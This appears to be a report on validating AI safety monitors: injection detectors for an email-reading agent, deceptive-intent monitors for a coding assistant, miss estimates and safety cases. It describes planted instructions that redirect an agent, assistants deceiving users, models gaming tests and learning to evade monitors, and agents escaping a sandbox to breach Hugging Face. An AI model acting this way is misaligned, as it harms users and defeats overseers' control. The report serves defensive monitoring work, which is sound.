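| Abstention where support is missing | A rule for withholding a verdict, the share of cases affected, and a fallback for them | The monitor has assessed every case that raises no alarm |
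| Revalidation after model changes | New tests on the updated model | The old error rates still apply |

If a monitor fails a criterion, its results don't support the corresponding claim in the last column, even if it does well on the other criteria. A monitor that fails the baseline test may still be worth using because it saves compute. Lacking independent labels undermines more of the claims, because several of the other tests also need labels.

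### A monitor for injections that an agent follows

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads emails and web pages on behalf of office workers. An injection monitor reads the agent's activations after each tool result and pauses the agent if it is about to carry out a planted instruction. The company wants to catch at least 90% of followed injections and will accept pauses in up to 1% of harmless tasks. These details are enough to state the monitor's intended use.

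To label test cases without using the monitor's score, the company plants instructions in test documents and lets the agent act in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions can do no harm. If a planted note tells the agent to forward an invoice to a particular address, the company can check the log to see whether it did. If the user's request might have led to the same action anyway, the company can repeat the task without the note and compare the results.

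The number of labelled cases limits what the company can claim. If the monitor catches every case, the company needs 29 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 90%, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the company needs 46. If the monitor catches 372 of 400 followed injections, its estimated detection rate is 93%, with a 95% interval from about 90% to 95%, so it just meets the requirement.

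The text-only baseline is a language model that reads the same record at the same moment. Suppose it catches 360 of the 400 injections, and the two monitors combined catch 384 with the same number of false alarms. Adding activations then raises the detection rate by six percentage points, from 90% to 96%.

The most obvious nuisance variable is the presence of a planted instruction, which an agent may read and ignore. The test includes cases where the agent follows the instruction and cases where it doesn't, so the company can check whether the monitor distinguishes them. It can also remove urgent language from planted notes and add harmless instructions, such as "please reply by Friday", to documents. Setting a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate to 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 independent harmless tasks not used in training.

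The company expects the agent to encounter new document formats and languages, and it tests each one separately. If the company has no test cases for scanned images, the monitor should report that it hasn't assessed them. If 10% of followed injections come from scanned images and the monitor detects 93% of the rest, it would catch only 83.7% of all followed injections, which is below the requirement. The company could require the user to confirm any action the agent takes after reading a scanned image, or exclude such documents from the intended use.

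When the company updates the agent, it may need new test tasks as well as new measurements. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that newer models may easily identify an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. A newer agent might recognise the planted notes as a test and ignore them, leaving the company with too few followed injections to measure how often the monitor detects them.

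Behaviour in tests can also differ from behaviour in production. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to "metagame", or reason about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests helped to compare models, but their error rates could not be taken as production error rates. The company therefore needs to check the injection monitor's results against labelled production traffic, which it can obtain by having people read a sample of logs.

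### Where a monitor for deceptive intent stops

Suppose the company also has an intent monitor, meant to halt a coding assistant's work session and call an engineer if the assistant intends to deceive the user. The company can write down this intended use and choose an error budget. If deception is rare, the company can set a threshold from ordinary sessions and measure how often the monitor interrupts work.

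The monitor fails at independent labels. The company can report detection rates for substitutes such as instructed lies, but not for deceptive intent itself.

Several other tests fail for the same reason. A text-only baseline can show which monitor better detects instructed lies, but not which better detects unprompted deception. The nuisance tests need uninstructed lies that someone has confirmed to be deliberate. Tests under shift can show that false alarms rise in a new programming language, but not whether detection falls. After an update, the company can measure false alarms again but still won't know how much deception the monitor misses.

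Better performance on the measurable parts doesn't fix this. If a manager asks whether the assistant deceived anyone last month, the right response is to give no verdict, even if the monitor raised no alarms.

### Uses that don't need the missing claim

The company could narrow the claim by redefining the monitor's target as "sessions in which the assistant's report contradicts the test log" and validating the monitor for that. An engineer can label these sessions without knowing why the contradiction arose. The new claim leaves out deception by omission and includes honest mistakes, so the company must also change the name on the dashboard. If staff still see a "deception score", they may rely on the original claim.

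The company could also use alarms only to choose sessions for review. To test this, an engineer could review 200 flagged sessions and 200 random ones without knowing which were which. If 30 of the flagged sessions and 4 of the random ones contain a serious false report, reviewers would find about 7.5 times as many such reports per hour by using the monitor. That is a good reason to use it, even if it responds to something other than intent. But the company should keep reviewing some unflagged sessions, because otherwise it won't find out what the monitor misses.

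OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's large-scale internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. The system begins with activation probes, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

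Such a sample gives an estimate of the probes' misses. If the company samples a share $s$ of unflagged sessions, the reviewer recognises a share $r$ of the bad ones, and it finds $c$ of them, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{c}{s\,r}$$

If a perfect reviewer finds three bad sessions in a 5% sample, the estimate is 60 misses, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 175. If the reviewer recognises only half of the bad sessions ($r = 0.5$), the estimate doubles. Finding none does not rule out a substantial number of misses, because even if there were 59, a 5% sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time. For deceptive intent, $r$ is unknown. If a kind of deception leaves no sign that the reviewer can recognise, $r$ is zero for that kind, and reviewing more sessions will not reveal it.

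A second detector helps most if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of false reports. If their misses are independent, only 4% of false reports will get past both, but if they miss the same cases, 20% will. A second probe trained on the same instructed lies will probably share many of the first probe's failures. A program that compares the assistant's report with the test log is a better choice, because it doesn't use activations or need a theory of intent. The company can measure how often both detectors miss known false reports, but it can't calculate that rate for deceptive intent, so the second detector lowers that risk by an unknown amount.

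Review also has to fit the available compute and staff. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. That figure covers the later stages as well as the probes. False alarms also limit how fast people respond. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic go out during working hours, and alerts for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are off.

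### Validation evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which break a claim about safety into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A monitor's test results support one of these smaller claims.

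For the injection monitor, the argument might start from an estimate of how many injections get through. If an agent performs $N$ tasks and follows an injection in a share $q$ of them, the monitor catches a share $d$, and the other safeguards fail in a share $b$ of the remaining cases, the expected number of harmful actions is

$$H = N\,q\,(1-d)\,b$$

If the agent runs a million tasks a month and follows an injection in one of every 10,000, there are 100 cases to catch. The company should use 90% for $d$, the lower end of its interval, which leaves 10 missed. If limits on the agent's permissions stop half of those, five remain. The company must then argue that five a month is acceptable, or strengthen another safeguard. It must also defend its estimate for $b$, because an injection that escapes the monitor may be of a kind that also escapes the permission limits.

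The company cannot defend any estimate of the intent monitor's detection rate, $d$, so a cautious safety case sets $d$ to zero. If the argument still holds, the monitor is an extra precaution; otherwise, the argument depends on an unmeasured detection rate.

Developers have begun to consider safety cases for training as well as deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

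The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall and for alerts that automatically pause an affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a case for deploying an agent would need separate evidence. The monitoring targets misaligned actions, which helps validation because investigators can check actions against logs and permissions. A developer could therefore measure recall on known kinds of unauthorised access, but that figure would not apply to hidden intentions or to kinds of action that no one has thought to test.

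OpenAI has since published evidence that such a case might use. It replayed the agents' behaviour from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with its current monitors running. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is good evidence that the full system can catch a repeat of that incident in time for people to respond. It is weaker evidence about other incidents, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this one. No independent group has published a check of the result. The report gives no detection rates, and the replay doesn't show how much the activation probes contributed.

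A safety case would also have to state how the developer uses the alarms. If training rewards a model for avoiding a monitor, the model may learn to behave badly without triggering it, and the earlier validation results would no longer apply. OpenAI has observed this with monitors that read the chain of thought, so when a training sample triggers its monitors, OpenAI neither changes the reward nor removes the sample from training. A developer that uses activation probes would be wise to do the same, and to record that the measured detection rate assumes this practice.

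By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and judges at each stage whether the combined safeguards are sufficient. A safety case has to describe the monitoring system actually in use. In August, OpenAI required monitoring that began with activation classifiers (probes) for all reinforcement learning with tools on its most capable models. By the end of October, it had dropped the probes from frontier training runs and used the language-model reviewer directly, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A safety case that relied on the probes to screen those runs would have needed a new argument within three months.
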